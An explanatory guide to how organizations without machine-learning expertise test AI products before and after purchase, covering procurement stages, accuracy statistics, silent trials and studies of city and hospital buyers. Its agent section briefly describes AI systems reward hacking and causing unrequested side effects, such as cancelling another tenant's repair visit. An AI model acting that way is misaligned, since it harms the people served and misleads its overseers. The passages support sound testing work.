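# How organizations without machine-learning expertise test AI systems before buying and deploying them

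## How an organization buys an AI system and where it can test it

Hospitals, city governments, ministries, schools and firms mostly buy AI systems instead of building them. The company that sells the system is the vendor, whether it built the underlying model or licensed it from someone else. A non-expert buyer is an organization that buys an AI system but has no staff able to build or technically evaluate one. It has to decide whether to pay for the product, and then whether to use it on real patients, pupils or benefit claims. It can test the product before either decision, but how well it can do so depends on the stage of the purchase and the type of product.

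Many buyers do little testing. Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges*, interviewed 11 US state and federal officials and concluded that procurement processes "rarely take performance and evaluation into account". The sample was small, and most of the officials knew technology well, so the study may understate the difficulty for an ordinary contracting officer.

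### One purchase from start to finish

A hospital might want software to flag chest X-rays with signs of lung cancer so that a radiologist reads those first. Before it has a product to test, it can measure how long reports take now, how many cancers the first reading misses, and whether its old images come with a reliable final diagnosis. It will need these figures later as the baseline for any claim of improvement. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advises departments to assess their data before they start procurement.

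Next, the hospital does market research. It reads public documents, calls other customers and perhaps issues a request for information, which asks vendors what they could offer without inviting bids. Some vendors will demonstrate the product at this point. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) says US federal agencies should seek demonstrations in conditions close to those of real use, including on the agency's own networks.

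Then the hospital publishes a request for proposals (RFP), a formal invitation to bid against published criteria, unless it orders from a list of pre-approved suppliers. The RFP is the best moment to secure a later test, because every bidder still wants the sale. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, recommends in *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) that buyers require a paid trial period and fix the scoring weights before anyone opens a proposal. A buyer can also release sample data to help vendors write better bids, and the UK government adds that all vendors should get the same data at the same time. The hospital can't reuse those cases for a blind test later, so it should hold back a second set.

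During scoring, a panel reads the vendors' written answers and may never use the product. But the US memo requires agencies to test the proposed systems as far as practicable before they choose, and says they should consider building a test environment on their own network. The Open Contracting Partnership suggests "bake-offs", in which competing products do the same task side by side. More often, the shortlisted vendors give a demonstration, and a vendor that brings its own cases can pick ones it knows its product handles well.

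Before signing a contract, a buyer can walk away but has seen little of the product. Once it has the product, it has much less bargaining power. *Evaluate*, part of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard for government AI, notes that a purchased system may need to be installed and connected before formal testing can begin. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* describes one way a Norwegian hospital trust dealt with this problem. The trust held long talks with each qualified vendor, then bought a platform instead of a single algorithm so that it could try products and replace them without a new procurement. The talks were slow and complicated, and the documentation on the clinical quality of its first tool, a fracture detector called BoneView, was still too limited to prevent mistrust.

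After signing a contract, the organization runs a pilot (limited real use by some staff or sites), rolls the system out and eventually decides whether to renew. The gaps between stages can be long. When England's National Health Service bought AI for chest diagnostics, it expected to agree contracts by November 2023. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* followed three regional hospital networks closely and found that they signed in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025 the tools were in clinical use in 43 of 66 hospital trusts. A test result from the bidding stage can therefore be more than a year old when doctors first use the tool.

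At renewal, the buyer has its first long run of results from using the system itself. It can act on them only if it recorded them and the contract lets it leave, which is one reason the Open Contracting Partnership favours a short first term with renewal tied to performance.

### The types of test, from cheapest to dearest

| Test | What happens | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor answers written questions about training data, accuracy, security and updates | Whether the answers hold for this buyer's cases |
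| Demonstration | The vendor runs the product while the buyer watches | How often it fails, since a session covers only a few cases |
| Vendor benchmark | The buyer reads a performance figure that the seller, or someone the seller chose, measured and published | Whether the test cases resemble the buyer's |
| Local validation | The product runs on the buyer's own past cases, and someone compares its output with the known outcomes | Live data feeds, and what staff do with the output |
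| Silent trial | The product runs on live cases while staff neither see nor act on its output | How staff respond to it |
| Pilot | Some staff or sites use it for a limited time | What would have happened anyway, unless there is a comparison group of similar people or cases without it |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides who gets the product, and researchers compare the outcomes | Whether the result carries over to other sites and later versions |

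The order is approximate, because a long pilot can cost more than a small trial, and local validation is cheap only if the buyer already has past cases with trustworthy answers. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on clinical AI, treats the silent trial as a safe way to learn how a model behaves on new data before anyone pays for a randomized trial.

A silent trial can reveal things that past cases hide. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, live data reflect the real mix of cases, variation between machines and workflow. In one NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team ran a chest X-ray tool this way and called it "shadow mode". They reviewed the hidden output afterwards, then used the findings to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

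The names for these tests vary, so a buyer should ask what a vendor's "pilot" or "silent trial" consisted of. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, for example, uses "pilot testing" to mean local validation, a controlled check on the institution's own cases. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, kept 75, and found wide differences in what researchers called these trials and how they ran them. Nearly all of the 75 reported measures of technical accuracy, but far fewer described checking the output against what clinicians at the site established about the patient. An accuracy figure is reliable only if the answers used to calculate it are correct.

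### Why AI is harder to check than ordinary software

Ordinary software follows rules that a tester can check case by case. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for UK public bodies, gives the example of a benefit for people with income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. The tester tries someone who meets both conditions, someone who fails one, someone who fails both, and someone earning exactly £20,000. If all the answers are right, the software almost certainly applies the rule correctly.

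No such list exists for chest X-rays. An AI model learns patterns from examples and gets some new cases wrong, and nobody can predict which ones. A tool that misses one cancer in ten can still give ten correct answers in a demonstration. The buyer has to estimate an error rate, which requires many cases and a clear idea of which errors to count. This is harder because the rate depends on the buyer's own data and the vendor may change the model after the sale.

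### Accuracy figures and how common the condition is

Suppose the X-ray tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, here 90 of every 100 X-rays with cancer. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, here 90 of every 100 X-rays without cancer. Neither figure answers the question a radiologist will ask on the first morning, which is how many of the alerts are right. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common cancer is among the X-rays:

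positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of cases that are truly positive. For 1,000 X-rays the same tool gives these results:

| X-rays with cancer | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
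| 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |

A vendor that tests its tool on a collection in which half the images show cancer can truthfully report that 90% of its alerts are correct. At a hospital where only 5% of X-rays show cancer, about 32% of alerts will be correct even if the tool works equally well, because it checks far more cancer-free images for each cancer it finds. That is 95 false alerts for every 45 correct ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. Taking a second look at 95 images may be worthwhile to find 45 cancers early, but doing 95 unnecessary biopsies would not be.

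"Accuracy", the share of all answers that are right, can mislead even more. At 5% prevalence this tool is 90% accurate, while a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns that non-experts confuse accuracy with precision, which is another name for positive predictive value. (Recall, which also appears in vendor documents, is another name for sensitivity.) Radiology and medical physics societies recommend in *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* that purchasers also check the product's labelling from the US Food and Drug Administration to see which population the figures came from and whom the test excluded, though that information is sometimes hard to get.

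Vendors also quote the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Many predictive tools give each case a score and trigger an alert when the score is above a threshold that someone has set. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a random X-ray with cancer scores higher than a random X-ray without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital can use it to compare products on the same cases, but not to predict how many alerts it will get at the threshold it chooses.

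### Distribution shift and later versions

The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they can change because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a severe case at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original images, it reached an AUROC of 0.90, with 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity.

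The team then ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020. On 523 kidneys the AUROC was 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 0%, meaning the model flagged every kidney. A buyer shown only the sensitivity would have missed this failure. The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than before (35 weeks on average against 61) and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was a change in the image file format from JPEG to PNG. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

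The first test could not have caught the fault, because its images came from the same store as the training images. Vendor benchmarks that use the vendor's own data have the same weakness. This case involved one model at one hospital, so it cannot show how often such failures occur. The Toronto team had also built the model and could examine how it worked. A non-expert buyer running the same silent trial would have seen the model's performance collapse but would have needed the vendor to explain why.

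The second silent trial is also relevant to the alert problem. It covered 711 kidneys, 75 of them obstructed, and the version with the 0.91 AUROC had 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. These figures imply that only about one alert in five was correct.

A good test result applies only to the version tested. Vendors retrain and replace models, and the Digital Transformation Agency cautions that a small change in data or settings can affect an AI system far more than it would ordinary software. Some systems keep learning during use, so they change without a new release. The agency advises buyers to ask the supplier whether theirs does this. Boban's framework calls for a retest whenever the model changes. A buyer that keeps its test cases and first results can retest without the expense of starting again.

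### Predictive tools, general assistants and agents

The X-ray reader is a predictive tool. It sorts or scores cases, and someone can eventually establish the correct answer for each one. Sensitivity, specificity and similar measures therefore apply directly, and a buyer can learn a good deal from local validation followed by a silent trial.

A general assistant drafts, summarizes and answers questions for staff in many different jobs. There are many acceptable ways to summarize a document, and the assistant can produce different text each time it gets the same request. Boban's framework therefore combines automatic scores with human judgement of correctness, tone and relevance, and adds prompts designed to provoke bad output. A buyer can still count some things, such as how many of a set of summaries contain a false statement. But much of an assistant's value depends on how employees use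 it, including whether they check its drafts and whether they spend the time it saves correcting them. Tests on past cases cannot measure this, so the buyer has to rely more on the pilot.

An agent takes actions, such as sending messages, changing records or placing orders, so its mistakes have effects before anyone reads them. It is also awkward to test silently, because each step depends on the result of the last. If the agent isn't allowed to send an email, for example, it gets no reply to handle. The buyer needs a sandbox, a copy of its systems with dummy records where the agent can act without harm. Boban's framework includes tests of how the system handles unfamiliar situations, whether human override works, and whether the system engages in "reward hacking", which means meeting its goal as written but not as intended. An example is a cleaning robot that earns its score by staying near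 the charging dock. Boban also suggests measuring how often staff overrule or reverse the system's decisions and how long a complete shutdown takes.

A product can change from one kind to another during a contract. If the vendor of an assistant adds the ability to send the emails it drafts, the buyer now has an agent, but its earlier tests did not cover actions. Under the US memo, agencies should consider requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features, which would give the buyer time to test them.

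## What a small in-house test can show

Suppose a city housing office wants to buy a tool that sorts tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. It has no data scientist, but it has thousands of old requests, and its staff know which ones turned out to be urgent. It can still run a local validation with 100 of those requests and a spreadsheet. A test of that size will usually expose a bad product, but it can't confirm that a product is as good as the vendor claims, and it will rarely show which of two good products is better.

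### Ninety correct out of 100

If the tool sorts 90 of the 100 requests correctly, its true rate is probably near 90%, but another random 100 might have produced 86 or 94. A 95% confidence interval puts a range on this luck of the draw. If the office repeated the test many times with fresh cases and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 90 out of 100 the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the tool may get one request in 18 wrong, or one in six. The calculation, known as the Wilson interval, is:

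[p + 1.96²/2n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 1.96²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + 1.96²/n)

Here p is the share correct in the test and n is the number of cases. Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 84% to 96%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this formula on simulated tests whose true rates they knew. With 100 cases, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the product makes no errors, because the interval shrinks to zero width, as if the office had proved the tool perfect. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead.

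Both formulas assume that the cases are a random sample and independent of one another. The office learns less from ten requests by one tenant about the same boiler than from ten requests by ten tenants. In the Toronto kidney study, the 523 kidneys in the first silent trial came from 150 patients, so the test had fewer than 523 independent cases. The housing office can avoid the problem by drawing one request per tenant.

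### No errors in 100

A perfect score also leaves room for error. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)^n. The office can ask how high p could be before a clean run became as unlikely as 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

By the rule of three, a system that makes no errors in 100 test cases could still have a true error rate of about 3%. At that rate, an office that handles 20,000 requests a year would missort 600 of them. The office would need about 300 test cases without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

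| Cases tested | 95% interval if 90% are correct | Highest plausible error rate if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |

IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Thirty is enough for a first look, but a system that passes all 30 could still fail in nearly one case in ten.

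### Telling two products apart

Two vendors are bidding. One tool is truly right 90% of the time and the other 95%, though the office doesn't know this. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If each product gets its own separate sample, the number of cases for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05] ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 432

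A slightly different version of the formula gives 435 cases per product. Either way, the office must prepare about 870 cases in total. With only 100 per product, it would have about a 27% chance of detecting the difference. The worse product would score at least as well as the better one in roughly one test in ten.

Testing both tools on the same cases usually takes fewer cases than testing them on separate ones. Most requests are easy for both tools and a few are too hard for both, and neither kind helps a buyer choose between them. Suppose that on 100 shared requests both tools are right on 87, only tool A is right on 8, only tool B is right on 3, and both are wrong on 2. Tool A scores 95 and tool B 90, but the comparison depends on the 11 requests where they differ. If the tools were equally good, each of those 11 would be like a coin toss, and 11 tosses split 8–3 or more unevenly about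 23% of the time. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. It also allows for some cases being harder than others, which is one reason *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, used it to compare two models word by word. A five-point lead on 100 shared cases cannot meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because even a 5–0 split happens by chance 6% of the time.

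Testing both products on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, by an amount that depends on how often the products fail on the same ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard and found that sharing cases cut the number required by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). For the tools that get 90% and 95% of requests right, Kotawala's formula gives about 227 shared cases if the correlation between their results is 0.5. The number falls to about 150 if the better tool is right on every request that the worse one gets right. An office that can prepare only 100 cases should therefore treat products a few points apart as tied, and choose on price or on which errors they make.

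Free software can do these calculations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a program that takes a spreadsheet of results and picks a suitable method. The program reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. *evalci* (2026) describes another program, which calculates Wilson intervals and runs paired tests. Both use the programming language Python, so someone in IT may have to install them.

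### Building the test

Zuva, a software vendor, argues that a buyer probably doesn't need an exhaustive test if many similar customers already use the product. Other customers' experience is useful evidence, but it can't reveal a fault in the buyer's own data, such as the change of image format in Toronto.

The office starts with a list of every request from a recent period and uses the spreadsheet to pick 100 at random, because staff would tend to choose memorable cases. Recent cases are better because a model's performance can fall over time. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around surgery. Two studies that tested a model on later patients found that its performance dropped substantially, and only nine publications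 tested a model at another institution. The vendor must not have used the chosen cases to develop the product. *ESR Essentials* (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025) makes the same recommendation to radiologists, even for tools that already carry the European CE mark.

If 5% of requests are urgent, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five urgent ones. A tool that flags all five could still catch only 57% of urgent requests in the long run. So the office adds a second set of perhaps 50 urgent requests, including gas leaks, badly spelled messages and anything else that would be harmful to miss. For medical images, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends including scans with severe distortion from metal implants and scans of unusual anatomy. The office should report results for the two sets separately, because a combined score would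 describe a mix of requests that the office never receives.

Before anyone sees the output, staff write down the correct answer for each case and what counts as matching it. Zuva gives the example of a tool that finds the end date of a contract with "90% accuracy". If the tool is counted as correct when it only finds the sentence containing the date, someone still has to read that sentence. The office should also check how accurately its own staff sort the same requests, since a tool that is 90% accurate may be better or worse than the current process.

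The office also has to fix the pass mark in advance, or it will be tempted to accept whatever score its favourite product gets. Suppose it needs a tool that is right at least 90% of the time. With 100 cases, a score of 96 or more puts the whole interval above 90%, and a score of 84 or less puts it entirely below. Anything from 85 to 95 is inconclusive. A tool with a true accuracy of 80% will score 84 or less in about 87% of tests, but one with a true accuracy of 95% will score 96 or more in only about 44%. After an inconclusive score, the office can add cases or go on to a silent trial, but it shouldn't announce that the product has passed.

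For summaries and other free text, two people should grade each output without knowing which product wrote it or what the other grader decided. A third person can settle disagreements, and the office should record how many there were. Even specialists such as radiologists can disagree about the correct answer. If the graders disagree on ten cases out of 100, a two-point difference between products means little. If each grader spends ten minutes per output, grading 100 outputs takes about 33 hours of combined work.

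With only 100 cases, it is simpler for people to grade them all than to use another AI model and correct its bias. Arawjo found that comparisons based on raw AI grades can produce false differences, even when the AI grader agrees closely with people. In one demonstration, a grader in "substantial agreement" with human raters would have led researchers to publish a false finding. To correct the AI grader's bias, people still have to grade some of the cases, at least 15 in Arawjo's software.

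The office should also weight errors by the harm they do. For example, tool A might make five errors, all urgent requests marked routine, while tool B makes ten, all routine requests marked urgent. If the office counts a missed emergency as 20 times as bad as a needless visit, tool A has 100 points of harm and tool B has 10, even though tool A is more accurate. IMDA suggests considering whether vulnerable people are affected and whether the product is connected to other systems. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the office should set them before it sees the results.

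Because a general assistant's answers vary, IMDA advises repeating at least part of the test and looking at the average, best and worst scores. Running the same 100 cases three times shows how consistent the product is on those cases, but the interval still has to be calculated with a sample size of 100, not 300.

The vendor should not get the test cases beforehand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that systems trained on test material may score higher than they would on unseen data. It advises keeping questions or answers private. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives the requests as soon as the test begins, but the office can still keep the correct answers private and hold back some cases for the next test.

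When the vendor updates the product, the office runs the old cases again and compares the results one by one. Comparing only the totals can miss a change, because a new version might correct six errors, make six new ones and still score 90. Someone should read the six new errors in case one involves a gas leak. The office should also add some recent requests at each retest, since the old ones will gradually become less like its current work.

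### Adding a silent trial

In a silent trial, the buyer runs the product on live data and records its answers, but hides them from staff, who work as usual. The buyer then compares the answers with what eventually happened. In Toronto, a separate research team recorded the predictions and later checked whether each child had surgery. The predictions had to be hidden because the study counted a kidney as obstructed if the child needed an operation. If the surgeons had seen the predictions, the model could have influenced their decisions to operate, and therefore the outcomes used to grade it.

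The trial tests the live connection and shows how many alerts staff would receive in a normal week. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats this number as important for judging whether staff could cope. The trial can also be easier to approve because it changes nothing for patients. Hospital governance teams allowed the NHS chest X-ray trial to go ahead as a service evaluation.

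How long the test should run depends on how often the important cases occur. If 5% of requests are urgent, the housing office needs about 2,000 requests to see 100 urgent ones. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run, covering 1,052 admissions, of a model that predicted how long children would stay in hospital. Results for subgroups take longer still. In the second Toronto trial, the model had 100% sensitivity for girls, but Kwong and colleagues tested it on only six obstructed kidneys from girls, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 61%.

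A buyer has to write its own test plan. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials in health care. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some trials used measures with no clinical value. A co-author of the review is now leading a project to develop guidance.

### Rare failures, staff behaviour and drift

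A tool that makes a serious error once in 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of getting through 100 test cases without one. IMDA recommends looking for rare failures by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke them. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the testers' requests aren't a random sample of real ones.

Only a pilot can show what staff will do once they see the output. They may ignore correct alerts or follow wrong ones. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that close agreement between staff and the product is hard to interpret, because it may mean that staff trust the product appropriately or that they have stopped checking it.

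Test results also go out of date. A cold winter or a new online form can change the requests that come in, even if the vendor doesn't change the product. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in health care, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models, so a buyer has few examples to copy. A buyer can grade 30 random live cases a month. One month's cases would reveal only a large drop, but a year's 360 cases would narrow the interval to about three points either side of the score.

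### Side effects of agents

An agent can make mistakes on the way to a correct result, and checking only the result can miss them. Suppose the housing tool can also book repairs, and the office asks it to bring forward a visit to a tenant with no heating. The visit appears in the calendar on the right day, so the grader marks the task correct. But the agent may have made room by cancelling another tenant's visit, or ordered the same part twice. IMDA describes a similar problem with assistants, which can give the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents.

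The office therefore has to compare the dummy records in its sandbox before and after each run. It first lists the changes that the task allows. Any other altered record, message or order counts as an error, even if the agent completed the task. The office then restores the sandbox so that one run can't affect the next. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful side effects could still be 3% after 100 runs without one. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 tasks a week would cause 30 harmful side effects a week.

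## How buyers choose: interviews and observation

A housing office that tries a tool on 100 of its own requests before signing a contract does more than many of the buyers researchers have studied. Three studies followed decisions, one in seven US city governments, one in a US hospital's radiology department, and one in the regional networks that bought chest-scan software for England's NHS. The researchers interviewed staff, read documents and, in the two health studies, sat in on meetings. This kind of evidence is good for showing what buyers asked and what they knew when they decided.

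### Scoring proposals in US cities

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies they could get from those cities. They recruited through professional contacts and introductions to those contacts' colleagues, because city staff were wary of talking to researchers they didn't know. Ten of the 19 worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents, and most had jobs in IT or innovation. Staff in a small town probably know less about AI than this group did. Even so, five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves.

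Fully competitive purchases usually followed six steps, under rules that also cover items such as pencils and school buses. The choice of product depended mostly on the request for proposals, the scoring and the demonstration. One procurement specialist showed the researchers how her city had scored a past IT purchase. Ten employees gave each proposal 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the project team. They then met to discuss the scores and pick three vendors for a live demonstration, so a vendor with a good product but a weak proposal would be eliminated before anyone had seen the product.

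The winner and the city then signed a contract, which in some cities the council had to approve. If a product was behind a vendor's paywall, the city could not test it locally before signing. Three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to, but only after the system had caused problems in use, when it was often too late to renegotiate. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed five support calls.

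Most cities had IT staff who reviewed new software. They typically checked its security, ease of use, set-up and compatibility with existing systems. Those checks suit ordinary software, which reviewers tend to assume works as programmed. The reviews didn't usually cover whether an AI system worked for its stated purpose, or whether the city's data resembled the data the system was trained on, so a product could pass without anyone asking how often it was wrong.

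One city team bought a chatbot without ever considering hallucinations, the false statements that a language model can present as fact. A participant said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Sales representatives strongly influenced what employees believed AI could do, largely through demonstrations that resembled pitches. Several employees had also found that vendors left out basic information unless asked.

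Some cities had begun sending vendors questions from the AI FactSheet, a template written by a coalition of local governments. But a privacy specialist said her department didn't know how to judge the replies. It might ask for a model's R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that the model accounts for, without knowing whether the figure was good enough. The guidance available to cities was designed to leave such thresholds to them.

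Reviewers also needed the authority to stop a purchase. One IT director turned down a product because the vendor said basic information about its performance was "proprietary". Her city required AI review, and its policy ruled out that answer. In other cities reviewers could only advise, and Johnson and colleagues found that many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

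Few employees tested products after the sale. Four described evaluating models themselves, while seven thought this was the vendor's job. In one city that had bought a gunshot detection system, the vendor provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so staff had to devise their own measures. Some employees pointed out that a vendor has little reason to report results that make its product look bad.

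### Purchases that bypass review

These cities acquired much of their AI without competitive procurement. Employees could buy anything below a set price with a government purchasing card, and in some cities they didn't have to tell anyone. A procurement director explained that price limits are meant to direct attention to the riskiest projects. But price is a poor guide to risk for AI. One city piloted generative AI for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

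Donated systems can escape review in the same way. The data company Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". Cities also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has negotiated. This saves months of work, but the second city often accepts the terms as they stand. Any testing by the first government would also have used that government's own cases.

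Vendors can add AI to software a city already uses, without the city making a new purchase. Six employees described struggling to switch off such features in products their city depended on. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process, which could also cover free and cheap tools. Unusually, one city built the review into its central purchasing system and was fairly confident of catching everything that passed through it. Where departments bought their own software, the IT office might learn about a tool only after staff had started using it.

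Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI through these informal routes. That is plausible, since free tools need no paperwork, but the study did not count purchases. It can't show what share of a city's AI goes unreviewed, or whether the unreviewed tools are the ones most likely to cause harm.

### Disputed correct answers at a hospital

Unlike the cities, a US hospital tested AI tools before deciding whether to adopt them. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed the hospital's radiology department from January to November 2019. They observed 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 interviews and studied the decisions of 23 managers. The managers were doctors trained in radiology, and some led AI research projects, so they were much better prepared than most buyers.

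The managers chose five tools for pilots, largely because their published accuracy was high. They relied on the AUROC, a measure radiologists had used for decades to judge imaging equipment. Calculating an AUROC requires a "ground truth", the answers that the testers treat as correct. The table shows where those answers came from in the developers' tests and in the hospital's own pilots.

| Tool | Supplier | Published score | Correct answers in the developers' test | Correct answers in the hospital's pilot |
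|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | Open source | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Outside research group | 0.989 | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two children's radiologists |
| Mammograms | Research group linked to the hospital | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
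| Breast ultrasound | Vendor | 0.88 | Laboratory results or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
| Chest X-ray triage | Open source | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Two senior chest radiologists in agreement |

(The brain tumour scores measure how far two outlines overlap. The others are AUROCs.)

At first the managers asked only who had labelled the data. They trusted labels from experienced specialists more than labels from novices, and one manager was frustrated that she couldn't find out who had labelled the bone-age images. When the pilots began, all five tools did worse than expected. For example, the brain tumour tool's outline included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

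While looking for an explanation, the managers began to ask how the experts had reached their answers. The radiologists in the mammogram tool's study had read each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, because the developers wanted to give people and software the same information. In practice, radiologists always compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and failing to do so would count as malpractice. The tool's published score was 0.11 higher than that of radiologists working without the earlier images they normally use.

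The managers then found the same weakness in their own answers. When they projected one of the hospital's brain tumour outlines on a screen, they saw patchy areas at the centre and disagreed about how to draw it properly. Several accepted methods give different results. Bone age was also difficult, because radiologists compare a child's hand with images in an atlas, hospitals use different atlases, and no further test can settle who is right. One manager admitted she had "no idea how good we are".

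Disagreement of this kind limits what any accuracy figure can mean. Suppose a tool and a radiologist each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so the tool scores 82% when the radiologist's answers count as correct. A perfect tool would score 90%, while a tool that made exactly the same mistakes as the radiologist would score 100% despite being wrong in one case out of ten. A 10% error rate is realistic, because research cited by Lebovitz and colleagues puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases.

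The disappointing pilots are therefore hard to interpret. The developers of the two breast tools had used biopsies or long follow-up, which are better evidence than the single radiologist's opinion that the hospital used for most of its cases, so some of the tools' apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. A manager who worked on the mammogram pilot said that sometimes the model was wrong and sometimes the radiologist was. The published account also describes the pilots mainly in the managers' words, so it doesn't show how far each tool fell short.

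The hospital still moved ahead with three of the five tools. The managers thought the brain tumour tool could hardly be worse than their existing way of measuring tumours, and they hoped the bone-age tool would help them improve a method with no agreed standard. They accepted the chest X-ray tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the images. They could tolerate it wrongly marking some cases as urgent as long as it didn't miss urgent ones. The future of the two breast tools was less clear. The ultrasound tool also made extra work because the doctor had to draw a box around each lump in two views.

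These decisions were reasonable in one respect, because the managers considered the consequences of an error in each use. But the poor results did not determine their decisions, and the pilots had not measured the time savings the managers hoped for. The study covers one department in 2019, and only the ultrasound tool came from a vendor. It is better evidence of how experts judge AI than of how they negotiate a purchase.

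Lifshitz-Assaf later turned the findings into advice for managers in *With AI, It's Still a Buyer Beware World*, from Smith School of Business. She recommends asking who labelled the data, what evidence they used, and whether they followed the standards of their profession. Where possible, the correct answer should come from a later event, such as a biopsy result. The housing office can apply the same rule by counting a repair request as urgent if it turned out to involve a gas leak, even if the person who first read it thought otherwise.

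### Buying chest-scan software for the NHS

In 2023 NHS England set aside £21 million for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. The evaluation team studied ten of the networks and six trusts, mainly between March and September 2024, through 51 interviews, 57 observations and 166 documents. The team published its first paper, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, in 2025. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*.

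The networks signed their contracts late, which delayed clinical use. The table gives the dates for the three networks the team followed most closely.

| | Contract signed | Live in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
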